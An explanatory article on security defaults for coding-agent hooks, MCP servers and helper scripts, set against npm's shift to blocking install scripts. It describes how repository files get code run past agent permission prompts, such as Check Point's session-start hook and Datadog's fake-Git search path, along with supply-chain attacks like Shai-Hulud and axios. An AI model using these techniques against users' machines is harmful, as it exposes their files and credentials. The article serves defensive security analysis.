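# Should coding agents run the scripts a repository declares? Security defaults for hooks and helper scripts

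## What is a repository-declared helper script, and what makes it run?

A repository-declared helper script is a command or program that a software project's own files configure an AI coding agent to run. It might, for example, reformat the code after every edit or fetch a temporary password for a cloud service. The project's developers write the configuration, and the command then runs on the computer of anyone who opens the project with the agent. The agent often starts it without any involvement from its language model and without asking the user to approve that particular command. Whether agents should run such commands by default is a question that arose earlier, in a slightly different form, for package managers, the tools that install other people's code.

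A repository is a project's folder of files together with the history of changes to them. A version-control program, nearly always Git, stores that history as a series of snapshots called commits. Developers copy ("clone") repositories to their own machines, from a colleague or from a stranger on a hosting site such as GitHub, and the copy includes settings files as well as code. Most projects also depend on code that outsiders have published. A package manager, such as npm for JavaScript, downloads and installs that code. Some packages include install scripts, which are commands the package manager runs during installation.

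### The agent program and the model inside it

*Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a language model that runs in a loop toward a goal, with access to tools. A program sends the model the task and the history so far. The model replies with text, which may include a request to use a tool, such as reading a file or running a shell command. The program carries out the request, in some cases after asking the user, adds the result to the history and sends everything back to the model. This continues until the model's reply marks the task as finished. The paper calls this program the harness; "agent program" is a plainer name for it.

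The model only produces text. The agent program opens the files, starts the processes and reads the settings. According to Anthropic's permissions documentation for Claude Code, its coding agent, the program also enforces the permission rules, so an instruction in a prompt can change what the model attempts but not what the program allows. More important here, the program can run a command that the model never requested.

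### Kinds of helper script

The clearest example is a hook, a command that the agent program runs whenever a certain event occurs in a session. In Claude Code, these events include the start and end of a session, a new message from the user, and the moments before and after the model uses a tool. In one example from Anthropic's guide to hooks, a hook runs the formatting tool Prettier on every file the model edits to keep spacing and quotation marks consistent.

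Suppose a small web project's settings file contains a single hook, which runs the project's own formatting script after each edit. The script reads a second file, which lists the team's style rules and any add-ons the formatter should load, and then formats the code to match. Three files determine what happens after an edit. Someone who reads only the settings file learns the script's name but not its contents, and reading the script as well still does not show them the rules or the add-ons.

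A repository can also get a command run without hooks, such as by declaring a local Model Context Protocol (MCP) server. MCP is a standard that agents use to reach outside tools, and an MCP server is a program that offers such tools. A remote server is a service on the web. A local server is a process that the agent program starts on the user's machine, as Datadog Security Labs' *Before the first prompt* (2026) explains. For example, a project might declare a local server that lets the agent look up tables in a test database.

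Anthropic's *Write a credential helper* defines a credential helper as an executable that prints a short-lived access token, which the calling program reuses until it expires. That page concerns a desktop app, but Claude Code works the same way with Amazon's cloud. According to Anthropic's setup instructions, when Claude Code detects that the user's credentials have expired, it runs the configured command to get new ones and retries the request. A harmless example is a company command that opens the staff sign-in page.

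Environment settings are a less obvious trigger because they need not contain a command. When a program calls another program by name, the operating system searches a list of folders, called the search path, and runs the first match. A project can put its own tools folder at the front of that list so the whole team uses the same version of a formatter. The same setting can also change which program runs under a familiar name elsewhere in the session.

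A skill is a folder of written instructions for a particular kind of task, and it can bundle scripts. A skill for writing release notes might include a script that lists the changes since the last release. Editor tasks are commands that a code editor such as Visual Studio Code offers for a project, for instance "build the documentation". They belong to the editor, not the agent, but they sit in the same repository, and developers often run an agent inside the editor.

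### Three ways to start the same script

The formatting script in the web project can start in any of three ways. The agent program can run it through a hook configured for edits, the model can request a shell command that runs it to tidy the code, or a person can type the command. These cases differ in who has a chance to stop the script. The script itself is the same each time, so if somebody had tampered with it, it could do the same damage in all three.

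Two checks can stop a command that the model requests. The first is the model's own judgement, since a model that has read a suspicious script may decline to run it. The second is the permission system. In manual mode, Claude Code shows the user a description of the command (such as "Run the test suite"), its exact text, and options to allow it once, allow commands of that form from then on, or refuse. By November 2026 a person was no longer the usual reviewer, because interactive sessions in the terminal and in Visual Studio Code start in auto mode by default. In this mode, a separate classifier model reviews the main model's actions and blocks those it judges unsafe, as Anthropic's security page describes.

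These checks have gaps even for the commands they cover, because the person or classifier approves a line of text whose effect can depend on the repository. For example, `npm test` runs whatever the project's package file lists under "test". Claude Code's rules partly account for this. In manual mode, it normally runs read-only Git commands without asking, but it asks when a command moves into a different folder and then calls Git there, because Git can run scripts that belong to the new folder.

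A hook goes through neither check. The agent program runs it without consulting the model, and the permission prompt covers only the model's requests. Hooks are designed to work this way. Anthropic's guide describes them as "deterministic control", meaning that certain actions always happen, whether or not the model would have chosen them. A team that wants every file formatted can use a hook instead of relying on the model to do it each time. But because the hook runs automatically, neither the model nor a person has a chance to object first. In the web project, nothing appears in the conversation when the formatting hook succeeds. Anthropic's hooks reference warns that command hooks run with the user's full permissions, so the script can read or delete any file that the user can.

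*Caught in the Hook* (Donenfeld and Vanunu, 2026) describes a test of Claude Code by two researchers at the security company Check Point. They gave a test project a hook that opened the calculator when a session began. When they started Claude Code and accepted the trust prompt, the question an agent asks on first opening a folder, the calculator opened immediately, with no further prompt. Claude Code did ask for approval when the model wanted to run a shell command, and the researchers had expected it to ask before running the hook too. They reported this to Anthropic in July 2025, and the wording of the trust prompt has since changed.

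Other kinds of helper script run in the same way. Datadog Security Labs tested two of them in 2026, both after the user had trusted the folder. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, a local MCP server declared in the project's settings started as soon as the project opened. Claude Code calls Git at startup to gather information about the repository, and a search path in the project's settings made it run a file from the repository instead of the real Git. Neither case required a reply from the model or an approved shell command. The researchers looked beyond hooks because Codex had added a separate review for them. A cautious user who opens an unfamiliar project and asks the agent whether it is safe may therefore be asking after the project's code has already run.

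A skill can run code with or without a request from the model. If the model reads a skill and then requests its bundled script, the usual checks apply. But some skills contain commands whose output the agent program inserts into the instructions before the model reads them. Datadog's researchers had shown earlier that a repository can use these commands to run code at that point.

When a person starts the script, the agent's protections don't apply, and the person may not know that a script is about to run. Docker's *Workspace trust* advises users to review an agent's changes before running anything it touched. It singles out Git's own hooks, which are older than agent hooks and separate from them, and which run when someone commits or pushes code. Changes to these files don't appear in Git's ordinary listing of changes. Opening a terminal can also start a script, because shells can execute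 code automatically based on a folder's contents, according to Microsoft's *Workspace Trust*. An editor task usually waits for a person to pick it from a menu, but its author can set it to start when the folder opens. In that case the editor starts the script, as the agent program does for a hook.

So the model's judgement and command approval protect against only one of the three triggers. A better model or a more careful approval prompt makes that trigger safer but doesn't reduce the risk from the web project's hook.

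### Where the settings live

Who can create a hook depends on which file the agent program reads it from. Claude Code's arrangement is one of the more elaborate, and Anthropic's *Settings files and precedence* ranks Claude Code's settings sources in this order.

| Level, highest first | Location | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Managed | A policy file on the machine, device-management policy, or the organisation's online console | Administrators |
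| Command line | An option at launch | The user, for one session |
| Project local | `.claude/settings.local.json` in the project, normally outside version control | The user, for one project |
| Shared project | `.claude/settings.json` in the repository | Anyone who can commit to the repository |
| User | `~/.claude/settings.json` in the home folder | The user, for every project |

When two files give different values for the same setting, the value in the higher-ranked file applies, and the repository's file ranks above the user's general one. This is convenient for a team that wants a project to behave the same way for everybody, but less so for someone who has just cloned a project out of curiosity. For example, Claude Code has a setting that turns off all hooks, but if a user sets it only in the home folder, a project's file can turn them back on. Using the same setting on the command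 line keeps hooks off for that session, because the command line ranks above the repository.

Claude Code combines the hooks from every level, so a project's hooks are added to the user's rather than replacing them. When several hooks respond to the same event, they all run, even if one of them blocks the action. A user's protective hook can therefore block the model's edit but cannot stop a hook that came with the repository from running.

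Administrators can use a managed setting to restrict Claude Code to hooks that they supply or that come from add-ons they require. Anthropic's instructions for managed settings also include a policy file that makes the program ignore permission rules from user and project files. Anthropic prevents repositories from controlling a few settings. Since version 2.1.257, for instance, a project file can no longer start a session in the mode that skips permission prompts. Repositories can still declare hooks, and Anthropic advises teams to commit the shared settings file so that everyone who clones the repository gets the same permissions, hooks and add-ons.

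Other agents keep their settings elsewhere. Codex, for example, reads project settings from a `.codex` folder. Claude Code reads a project's MCP server configuration from a separate file, `.mcp.json`, which a team can also commit.

### What the scripts are good for

Developers would lose something useful if agents refused all of this by default. The smallest loss would be formatting after edits, since without the hook somebody has to fix the layout later or rely on the model to do it each time. Shared MCP servers save more work. Donenfeld and Vanunu, who attacked the mechanism, acknowledge that it gives each developer the same connections to files, databases and GitHub without manual setup. Credential helpers also serve a security purpose, because a short-lived token is less useful to a thief than a permanent key in a file.

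Some hooks restrain the agent. Anthropic's guide includes one that keeps the model from editing sensitive files such as `.env`, where projects often store passwords. Before each edit, the agent program passes the file's path to a script in the project, which compares it with a list of protected names. If the path matches, the script exits with a specific code, and the program cancels the edit and gives the model the reason.

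An agent that declined to run repository hooks would skip this guard along with any hostile hooks, leaving only the ordinary permission rules to control the edit. That would remove some protection, but less than it may seem, because the guard covers the model's editing tools but not shell commands, which can also change files, and by default the edit proceeds if the script crashes. An organisation that depends on such a check can put it in managed settings, where no project file can turn it off.

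### How common the files are

*Scanning the Harness* (Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct count, based on scans of 3,171 public GitHub repositories dated September 2026. It classed 511 of them as collections of skills and 2,660 as "setups", projects with at least two kinds of agent component. Of the setups, 1,988 (75 percent) had skills, 1,063 (40 percent) had MCP configuration, and 533 (20 percent) had hook or settings files.

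These rates come from a sample that favours projects advertising their agent tooling, so they don't represent GitHub as a whole. The researchers found candidates through topic labels, mentions of agent files in project descriptions, thirty curated lists and add-on marketplaces. Of the 9,295 candidates, they removed 3,065 with no agent component, 1,633 with only written instructions, and 1,322 with a single kind of component and fewer than five skills. The 1,063 are about 11 percent of all the candidates, although some of the sparse repositories they removed may also have had MCP configuration. The sample excludes private company code, where shared settings are arguably most useful.

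The categories also include more than helper scripts. A settings file may contain no hooks, and an MCP entry may point to a remote service that starts nothing locally. However, the study found that in 260 setups, about a quarter of those with MCP configuration, an entry named a software package without fixing its version, typically through a tool that fetches the package and runs it. Most of these packages are local programs, and because their versions aren't fixed, an unchanged settings file can start different code from one month to the next. The study examined the files without running them, so it provides no evidence of how often any of these programs started or did harm.

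An older and cruder measure of volume comes from Robbes and his co-authors, who searched GitHub on 20 October 2025 and got roughly 141,000 matches for Claude Code's project folder and 98,000 for that of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. These figures don't show how many projects have a working hook, because the search counted matches and the folders hold instructions as well as settings.

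Kapner and colleagues also found that in 165 setups (6.2 percent), the repository's settings or skills contained requests for broad advance permission, such as permission to run any shell command or any Python program without a prompt. These requests affect the one trigger where approval does apply, because the files that supply the scripts also specify that the model may run them.

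## How did package managers come to block install scripts by default?

npm, the standard package manager for JavaScript, ran install scripts automatically from its beginnings until July 2026. When a developer installs one package, npm also fetches the packages it depends on, the packages those depend on, and so on down. Any of them can include an install script, and npm ran each one with the developer's full permissions before the project had used any of the package's code. An average npm package relies on 79 others, according to a figure that *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (2026) takes from earlier research. The developer chose one package and may never have heard of the rest.

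Install scripts let a user get a working package with one command. Some JavaScript packages contain parts written in a language such as C++, which must be compiled for the user's processor and operating system. An install script can do that during installation. If a package includes a particular build file, npm starts the compiler even when the author has written no script. Other packages are thin wrappers around a large program, which their install scripts download. The security company Socket gives the browser-testing tools Cypress, Playwright and Puppeteer as examples.

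### How many packages use them

The usual figure for the share of npm packages with install scripts is 2.2 percent. It comes from *What are Weak Links in the npm Supply Chain?* (Zahan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2021), which used metadata for 1.63 million packages, downloaded on 7 June 2021. The study excluded about 136,000 packages that no other package depended on, because npm had replaced them for security reasons, their authors had abandoned them, or they lacked both a licence and a source repository. Of the remaining 1,494,105 packages, 33,249 had an install script.

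Few packages have install scripts, but many projects can depend on one that does. If scripts were spread evenly, a project that depends directly or indirectly on 79 packages would include one or two with scripts. Of the 14,892 most used packages, 362 had install scripts, and those 362 averaged 34.6 million downloads a year. Blocking install scripts would therefore affect few packages, but many developers would eventually use one of them.

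Zahan and colleagues also obtained descriptions of 3,635 malicious packages from npm and found that 3,412 of them, or 93.9 percent, had at least one install script. npm had already caught these packages, so the figure may overstate how often attackers use install scripts, which are easy to spot. Even so, install scripts were far more common among known malware than among packages in general. To find malicious scripts by their wording, the researchers searched the ordinary packages for suspicious terms, such as the names of download tools and password files, but only 11 of the 74 matches were malicious.

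### The 2016 warning

Sam Saccone, a developer, told npm in January 2016 that install scripts could carry a worm, a program that spreads by copying itself. The CERT Coordination Center, which publishes warnings about software flaws, made the report public that March. CERT/CC's *npm fails to restrict the actions of malicious npm packages* (2016) attributes the danger to a combination of features: npm kept package authors logged in until they logged out, projects normally accepted new versions of their dependencies automatically, and nearly everyone used the same central registry. A script running on one author's machine could therefore copy itself into all of that author's packages and publish new versions, which other authors would then install.

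npm replied within four days that the feature worked as intended. In its statement to CERT/CC, it called install scripts intrinsic to npm and to many other package managers, and said it had weighed security against usefulness. Anything short of disabling them would mean predicting what a given script was going to do, which npm compared to the halting problem, a question that no program can answer in every case. It planned to rely on a switch that could stop all publishing once someone had spotted a worm, and on removing the infected versions afterwards.

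In its blog post *Package install scripts vulnerability*, npm also argued that blocking install scripts does not make a malicious package safe, because the package can still do its damage when the developer's program loads it. People would repeat this argument for the next ten years. For anyone still worried, npm pointed to the `--ignore-scripts` option, which turned scripts off for one installation or permanently.

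Bruant (2016), in *Defeating the npm worm*, objected that an option would protect only the people who had read about it. Newcomers would miss the blog posts, and people who reinstalled npm would forget to set it again. The option was also hard to use even for those who knew about it, because it turned off every script, including the project's own. A team that needed one package to compile something had to find another way to run that step.

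Bruant did not want npm to block scripts, though. He reasoned that developers who had to run useful scripts by hand would also run malicious ones unless they read them all. He proposed running scripts with restricted access, so that they could write to the project's folder but not read the rest of the disk or change the project's list of dependencies. He built a rough version with Docker, which runs programs in isolated containers, and suggested that npm offer something similar as an option for about a year before making it the default. npm did not take this approach in 2016 or ten years later.

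### Other package managers move first

In November 2021 npm's developers discussed Francisco Tolmasky's proposal to make install scripts opt-in. According to the meeting notes (npm, 2021), Myles Borins worried that such a large change would discourage people from upgrading, and Bradley Farias had seen builds break when he installed without scripts. Isaac Schlueter, npm's creator, agreed that the change would reduce the attack surface but pointed out that npm would still install the code and help people run it. Tolmasky replied that whether this matters depends on what the code is for. Someone building a web page expects a package to run in a visitor's browser, where it can do little, and does not expect installing it to endanger their own computer. The participants asked for data on what install scripts were doing. The proposal received 369 thumbs-up on GitHub but failed because it was considered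 too disruptive.

Other package managers adopted different defaults over the next few years. Composer, PHP's package manager, did not run the scripts of a project's dependencies, and in December 2021 it began to require approval for each plugin too. In JavaScript, Bun blocked install scripts from its first version that could install packages, except for those of about 400 well-known packages on a built-in list. Most users therefore don't have to approve scripts themselves, but an attacker who takes over a listed package can run scripts on the machine of anyone who installs it with Bun's default settings. Deno, which competes with Node.js for running JavaScript outside the browser, has no such list and runs no install scripts without approval.

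pnpm was a different case because it had an existing user base to disturb. Version 10, released in January 2025, stopped running dependencies' scripts. Kochan (2025), in *pnpm in 2025*, the project's lead maintainer, describes the old behaviour as trusting the whole dependency tree to run arbitrary code. The change came eight months before the worm that finally proved Saccone right, so pnpm was not reacting to it.

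### Three attacks in nine months

That worm, Shai-Hulud, spread through npm in September 2025. CERT/CC thinks it probably began with the theft of package authors' login details. The install script in each infected package searched the machine for more credentials. When it found a package author's, the worm used them to publish infected versions of that author's other packages. This method was close to the one in the 2016 report. npm had planned to halt worms after someone noticed them, but this one still infected more than 500 packages.

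The attack on axios, a library for sending web requests, was narrower but targeted a much more widely used package. The two release lines involved typically have over 100 million and 83 million downloads a week, according to *North Korea-Nexus Threat Actor Compromises Widely Used Axios NPM Package* (Larsen, Lenz and colleagues, 2026). On 31 March 2026 an attacker published a new version in each line. Both versions listed an extra dependency whose install script fetched a backdoor for Windows, macOS or Linux. The script then tried to delete itself and restore a clean copy of the file that had called it, so a developer who looked afterwards might have found nothing wrong.

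The attacker had spent about two weeks targeting the lead maintainer. *Axios Supply-Chain Attack* (Solar Designer, 2026) relayed the maintainer's account to a security mailing list. According to that account, someone posing as a company's founder approached the maintainer and invited them to a convincing Slack workspace, then to a video meeting. During the meeting, a message said that something on the maintainer's computer was out of date. The maintainer installed the missing item, which gave the attacker control of the machine. When users began to report the bad versions, the attacker used the maintainer's account to delete their reports. npm removed the versions at 03:15 UTC, a little under three hours after the first appeared.

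On 17 June 2026 the same thing happened to Mastra, a framework for building AI agents. This time the attacker used the account of a former contributor who could still publish. Chainguard's *@mastra npm scope takeover* counts 143 affected packages, with more than 30 million combined monthly downloads. The attacker made each one depend on an imitation of dayjs, a popular date library. According to Microsoft (2026), the attacker published a harmless copy of dayjs the morning before, added the malicious install script in a second version about 18 hours later, and released the altered Mastra packages within the following half hour. Microsoft attributes both this attack and the one on axios to a North Korean group it calls Sapphire Sleet. Larsen and colleagues call the axios attackers UNC1069, which Microsoft treats as overlapping with Sapphire Sleet.

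The added dependency was the only change to the main Mastra package, and nothing in the package's own code called it. The same was true of axios. In both cases, the malicious code could start only through the install script, so a package manager that blocked the script would have left the code unused on the disk. This is good evidence for blocking scripts, but both attackers faced a package manager that ran them. If scripts had been blocked, the attackers could have put the code in axios or Mastra itself.

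### npm changes its default

On 14 May 2026, about six weeks after the axios attack, npm's developers received a second proposal to block install scripts. JamieMagee (2026) listed Shai-Hulud and axios among the reasons for it and promised to introduce the change gradually, to address the complaint that had stopped the first proposal. The developers accepted it on 8 June. The attack on Mastra came nine days later, so it did not influence the decision. GitHub (2026), which owns npm, announced the change that month, and npm 12 followed on 8 July.

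The proposal *Make install scripts opt-in* describes npm as the last major JavaScript package manager to run all install scripts by default. That was correct, but it had only recently become true. The proposal dates Yarn's change to 2020, whereas Yarn announced on 17 April 2026 that version 4.14 would turn scripts off by default, and the release notes for that version confirm it. Before then, Yarn users had to turn scripts off themselves. Yarn 1, which some projects still use, can only turn them off for all packages at once.

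| Release | Date | What it does by default |
|---|---|---|
| Bun | Since it could install packages | Blocks install scripts except for about 400 listed packages |
| Deno | Since it could install npm packages | Blocks install scripts |
| pnpm 10 | January 2025 | Blocks install scripts |
| Yarn 4.14 | April 2026 | Blocks install scripts |
| pnpm 11 | April 2026 | Also holds back versions less than 24 hours old |
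| npm 12 | July 2026 | Blocks install scripts, including compiler runs that npm used to start by itself |

npm 12 goes further than scripts. By default it also refuses dependencies that come straight from a Git repository or from a web address outside the registry. The reason for the Git rule resembles the search-path problem that Datadog Security Labs found in Claude Code. A dependency fetched through Git could bring a settings file that changed which program npm ran as Git, and this worked even for people who had turned install scripts off. The release notice, GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026), also takes up the stolen-login half of the 2016 warning. Some access tokens let automated systems publish packages without a second check of the author's identity, and GitHub plans to withdraw that ability around January 2027, so that a person has to approve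 each such release.

### The case against blocking, and the answers to it

The most obvious objection to blocking install scripts is that it breaks some packages. According to Socket, packages that need approval under npm 12 include the database library better-sqlite3, the password library bcrypt and the desktop-app framework Electron. If npm skips the script that compiles such a package, the installation can appear to succeed, and the program may fail only later, when it tries to load the missing part. A developer who doesn't know about the new default could take a while to find the cause.

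Package authors had removed much of this problem before npm acted. Many now publish a prebuilt version for each common system and let the package manager choose the right one, so nothing has to be compiled on the user's machine. The proposal lists the widely used build tools esbuild, SWC and Rollup among those that have switched. Switching doesn't always end the need for approval, though. The image library sharp also publishes prebuilt versions, but Socket still lists it among the packages whose scripts npm 12 will block. The proposal leaves open how many packages still use install scripts, and researchers were still quoting the 2021 figure of 2.2 percent in March 2026.

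Blocking scripts by default also creates work, because somebody has to decide which ones to allow, and a person who faces a long list may approve all of it. pnpm's maintainers have faced this problem since early 2025 and have responded mostly with tools. Version 10.1 added a command that shows the packages waiting for a decision and lets the developer pick from them. Later versions let a team approve a specific release of a package, and a setting with "dangerously" in its name restores the old behaviour. The maintainers kept the default and made it stricter in version 11, which stops the installation when a script is unreviewed instead of skipping the script with a warning, as version 10 did. This is more annoying, but the developer learns at once what is missing.

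The new default doesn't seem to have driven users away. Kochan reports that pnpm's downloads doubled in 2025, the first year it blocked install scripts by default. Many other things could explain the growth, and download counts include automated builds, but the figure is hard to reconcile with the fear that blocking scripts would make users leave.

npm's own argument from 2016, that a malicious package can do its harm later anyway, got its fullest answer in the 2026 proposal. Build servers often install packages that they never run. Many organisations install automatically whenever somebody suggests a change to the code, before a reviewer has looked at it. A mistyped package name takes effect immediately if the package has an install script, whereas without one the developer has time to notice the mistake. These are real differences, and they matter most for machines that only build or bundle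 code. They matter less to a developer who installs a package and runs the project's tests a minute later, since the tests load the package and give its code the same access that the script would have had.

Some people thought the proposal did not go far enough. In the GitHub discussion, Bruno Borges asked why npm should keep install scripts at all, since any approval system allows careless approvals. Leo Balter replied that a small number of legitimate packages still depended on them and had no clean way to work without them. Blocking scripts by default was the compromise between these positions, and npm can still tighten the rule later.

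### Waiting a day

Blocking install scripts does not stop malicious code in the rest of a package. Since version 11, pnpm has also refused by default to install any package version less than 24 hours old. This gives other people time to find and report malicious code, whether it is in an install script or elsewhere in the package. The delay had been an optional setting since version 10.16.

This delay would have worked well against the axios attack. Outsiders noticed the bad versions within about 40 minutes, and npm had removed them after three hours, long before pnpm 11 would have accepted them. In the Mastra attack, publishing a harmless version of the fake date library first would not have got around the rule, because pnpm counts each version's age separately and the malicious version was 19 minutes old when the altered Mastra packages appeared.

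Delaying new versions also delays security fixes, so it means "choosing a threat against another", as Bruant put it in 2016 when he considered whether npm should stop accepting new versions automatically. A day is a short wait for most fixes, but it may be too long when attackers are already exploiting the flaw. The rule also depends on somebody discovering the malware within the day. Bruant also worried about a worm that published no more often than a normal author would, and code like that could easily pass a 24-hour limit.

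Other package managers offer the delay but have been slower to turn it on by default. Yarn added a setting for it in September 2025, and the University of Cambridge's *use package managers securely* instructs developers to set it to three days. npm added its own version in February 2026 but left it off by default. pnpm can also compare how successive versions of a package were published and refuse a new one with weaker proof of origin. That check would have suited the Mastra attack, because every earlier version of the main package had come from the project's automated release system and the attacker published the malicious one by hand.

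### Where build code still runs

Outside JavaScript, most package managers have not followed. *install script allowlists* (2026), a survey of several dozen tools from June 2026, found only a handful that ask for approval package by package. Rust's package manager, Cargo, takes the older approach. It downloads dependencies as source code and compiles them on the user's machine, first running any build script a package includes. Other packages contain macros, which are code that runs inside the compiler. Both run with the user's full permissions. A package's author can turn off its build script, but someone who depends on the package can't. A request to confine build scripts has been open since 2018 and one for an allowlist since April 2024, but neither had led to a change by the time of the survey.

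Python's standard installer, pip, still runs code from some packages by default. Most popular packages come as wheels, ready-built archives that pip unpacks without running any code from them. When no suitable wheel exists, pip falls back on the source version and runs the package's build code. In 2012 a user filed a complaint titled "pip should not execute arbitrary code from the Internet", but pip still has no list of packages allowed to run build code. It does let users refuse source versions and then name exceptions, which is fairly close to such a list. uv, a newer Python installer, has separate settings for individual packages. Wheels are not entirely safe either. Before pip 25.0, a malicious wheel could overwrite part of pip itself, and pip would run the altered code before it finished installing.

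A few systems keep install scripts but limit what they can reach, roughly as Bruant wanted in 2016. *install script allowlists* describes how opam, the OCaml package manager, has since 2018 run every package's build and installation commands without network access or write access to most of the disk. Packages can still compile what they need, and nobody has to approve the scripts. The npm proposal set this approach aside as harder to build and more likely to break existing packages, but noted that npm could still add it alongside the allowlist.

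## How does a default-deny installer work, and what does it miss?

A default-deny installer runs install scripts only for the packages on an allowlist. npm 12 keeps this list in the `allowScripts` field of `package.json`, the file that names a JavaScript project and its dependencies.

### One installation, step by step

Suppose a developer adds `canvas`, a drawing library that has to be compiled, to a web project. npm works out which versions of canvas and its dependencies the project needs, then downloads and unpacks them into the project's folder. It also keeps a lockfile, which records each package's exact version, its source and a digest of its contents (a short fingerprint that changes if the contents change).

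Before running canvas's install script, npm looks for a matching entry in `allowScripts`. An entry of `true` lets the script run, and `false` blocks it. Here there is no entry yet, so npm skips the script. According to npm's documentation, the command ends by listing the packages whose scripts it skipped. The installation succeeds, but canvas can't work until something compiles it.

The developer can bring up the list again with `npm install-scripts ls` and should now find out what the script does. npm gives limited help with this. Gooding (2026), in *npm v12 Ships With Install Scripts Off by Default*, notes that the approval tool shows the command each package wants to run but not which files the command uses or whether it contacts the network. For canvas, the developer learns only that something will be compiled. One contributor has proposed a fuller report that would also flag scripts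 changed since the last approved version. Without it, the developer has to open the package and read the code to review the script properly.

If the developer is satisfied, they run `npm install-scripts approve canvas`, which records the approval in `package.json` as an entry such as `canvas@3.1.0`. To run the script, the developer then enters `npm rebuild`, as npm's changelog describes. GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) advises committing `package.json`, which shares the approval with colleagues and build servers that install the project.

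The list protects colleagues only if they have a recent npm. ApostropheCMS's *npm v12 install scripts* warns that npm 11.16, the first version with the full set of warnings, still runs unapproved scripts and only reports what npm 12 would block. Teams can make the older version stricter. A patch proposed for WordPress, for example, refuses every dependency's install script and makes the installation fail if there is an unreviewed one.

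### What an approval covers

npm and pnpm agree on the basic design but differ in several details, which pnpm's *Build Settings* sets out for pnpm's side.

| Choice | npm 12 | pnpm 12 |
|---|---|---|
| File that holds a project's approvals | `package.json` | `pnpm-workspace.yaml` |
| What an approval can cover | Every version of a package, or exact versions | Every version of a package, or exact versions |
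| Response to an unreviewed script | Skips it and finishes normally | Skips it and ends with an error |
| What a refusal can cover | Normally every version | Every version, or exact versions |
| Effect of the setting that allows all scripts | Overrides refusals | Leaves refusals in force |

npm's approval command records the exact version unless the developer asks otherwise. When canvas 3.1.1 comes out, the old entry no longer matches, and npm skips the script until somebody approves the new version. An entry with only the package's name avoids this repeated work. It also means that an attacker who takes over the canvas author's account can publish a new script and have it run in every project with such an entry. *Make install scripts opt-in*, the proposal behind npm's change, allows a list of exact versions but rejects ranges such as "anything before version 4", because a range would approve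 versions that nobody has reviewed.

The proposal's designers also considered a milder safeguard for approvals by name, in which npm would block a package that gained an install script after having none. They dropped the idea because it would miss a package that replaced a legitimate script with a malicious one. *Make install scripts opt-in* points out that approving exact versions covers both cases.

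A version number is only useful if the files it refers to stay the same. During the discussion of the proposal, JamieMagee argued that the package name, the version and the lockfile's digest together tie an approval to the package's exact bytes. AllanOricil replied that an approved script might download a program from a fixed web address. Whoever controls that address can replace the program without changing the package or its digest. This limit matters because downloading a large program is one of the main legitimate uses of install scripts.

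pnpm had a simpler version of this problem. It stored no digest for packages that came directly from a web address, so the server could send different code at each installation even though the team had committed a lockfile. GitLab's *CVE-2025-69263* (2026) describes the flaw. pnpm 10.26 fixed it by recording a digest at the first download.

A project can install one package under another's name, and the npm registry doesn't check that the name inside a package matches the one its author published it under. If npm matched approvals by either name, a malicious package could use a well-known package's approval. npm therefore compares each approval with the source recorded in the lockfile, which the package can't choose. Packages bundled inside another package's archive have no source of their own, so the proposal blocks their scripts and offers no way to approve them.

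### Skipping, failing and refusing

Teams that don't want npm to finish with compiled parts missing can turn on a strict mode. npm then stops before running any scripts if it finds an unreviewed one. Gooding describes this mode as aimed at build servers, where there may be nobody to read the warning. pnpm fails by default on every machine if it finds an unreviewed script. It also adds an entry for each unreviewed package to the project's file, with a placeholder that the developer changes to "true" or "false".

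An explicit refusal is useful even though the installer already blocks scripts from unlisted packages, mainly because it records that somebody has reviewed the package and decided it doesn't need its script. npm then stops listing the package as unreviewed. `approve --all` approves every remaining script at once but leaves refusals in place, so a colleague can't reverse the decision by accident. Reversing it requires editing the file by hand.

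pnpm keeps refusals in force even when a developer turns on its setting to allow all builds. npm's equivalent ignores the whole list, including the refusals. npm's *Config* strongly discourages using it except as a temporary escape during migration. pnpm's version seems the better design, because a team that needs the escape for one troublesome package doesn't lose every decision it has already made.

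### Installations outside a project

Some installations have no `package.json` to hold a list of allowed packages. `npm install -g` installs a tool for use in any folder, and `npx` can fetch a package and run it once. In both cases, the user has to name the allowed packages in a command-line option or in personal settings. npm rejects the command-line option inside a project because, according to the proposal, a team's policy belongs in a shared file, and people would copy the option from a package's instructions without thinking.

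Blocking install scripts gives little protection when a package is run with `npx`, because `npx` goes on to run the package anyway. This matters for coding agents because repositories often use `npx` to start a local MCP server. If the package is malicious, it can still do harm when the server starts.

### Places where the allowlist didn't apply

An allowlist works only if the installer checks it wherever a package might run code. Both npm and pnpm missed some of these places.

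The clearest case is CVE-2025-69264, a publicly reported security flaw in pnpm 10.0.0 through 10.25. Packages from the npm registry arrive ready to install, but a package fetched from a Git repository arrives as source code and may need preparation first. pnpm installed such a package's dependencies and ran its preparation scripts during the fetch, before the build stage, where it checked install scripts against the allowlist.

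Corgea's *pnpm v10+ Bypass "Dependency lifecycle scripts execution disabled by default*, which reproduces the security advisory, traces the mistake to the code that fetches packages. That code checked a separate option, disabled by default, that blocks all scripts, but it didn't check the allowlist. A malicious Git package could therefore run code without approval or a warning, although pnpm 10 was supposed to block dependencies' scripts. An attacker could also reach a project indirectly by taking over one of its ordinary dependencies and adding the Git package to it. MITRE's *CVE-2025-69264* lists a proof of concept but no attacks.

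Kochan announced the fix in *pnpm 10.26*, which applies the allowlist to preparation scripts too. Approving a package by name no longer covers a copy from Git, since anyone can create a repository with that package name. The developer has to approve the repository's address, with or without a particular commit. Leaving out the commit saves work when the repository changes often, but it also approves all future commits.

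npm's own gap with Git packages, whose settings files could replace the Git program, took two releases to close. In February 2026, npm 11.10 added an option to refuse Git packages, but GitHub's *npm bulk trusted publishing config and script security now generally available* says it left the option off to avoid breaking existing projects. npm 12 turned it on. Developers who need Git packages can allow only those that the project itself names, which keeps out any that its dependencies try to add.

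npm's automatic compiler runs left another gap. A file called `binding.gyp` triggers them, and Gooding reports that attackers in the Miasma campaign used a small one to run malicious code without declaring an install script. Security scanners that only looked at declared scripts missed it.

The same detail could have led npm to miss some packages, because its lockfile marks packages that have install scripts but not those whose only trigger is `binding.gyp`. The proposal therefore requires npm to also look for the file in each installed package. pnpm covered a related case in version 12.4, when it began requiring approval for packages that gained a build file through a local patch.

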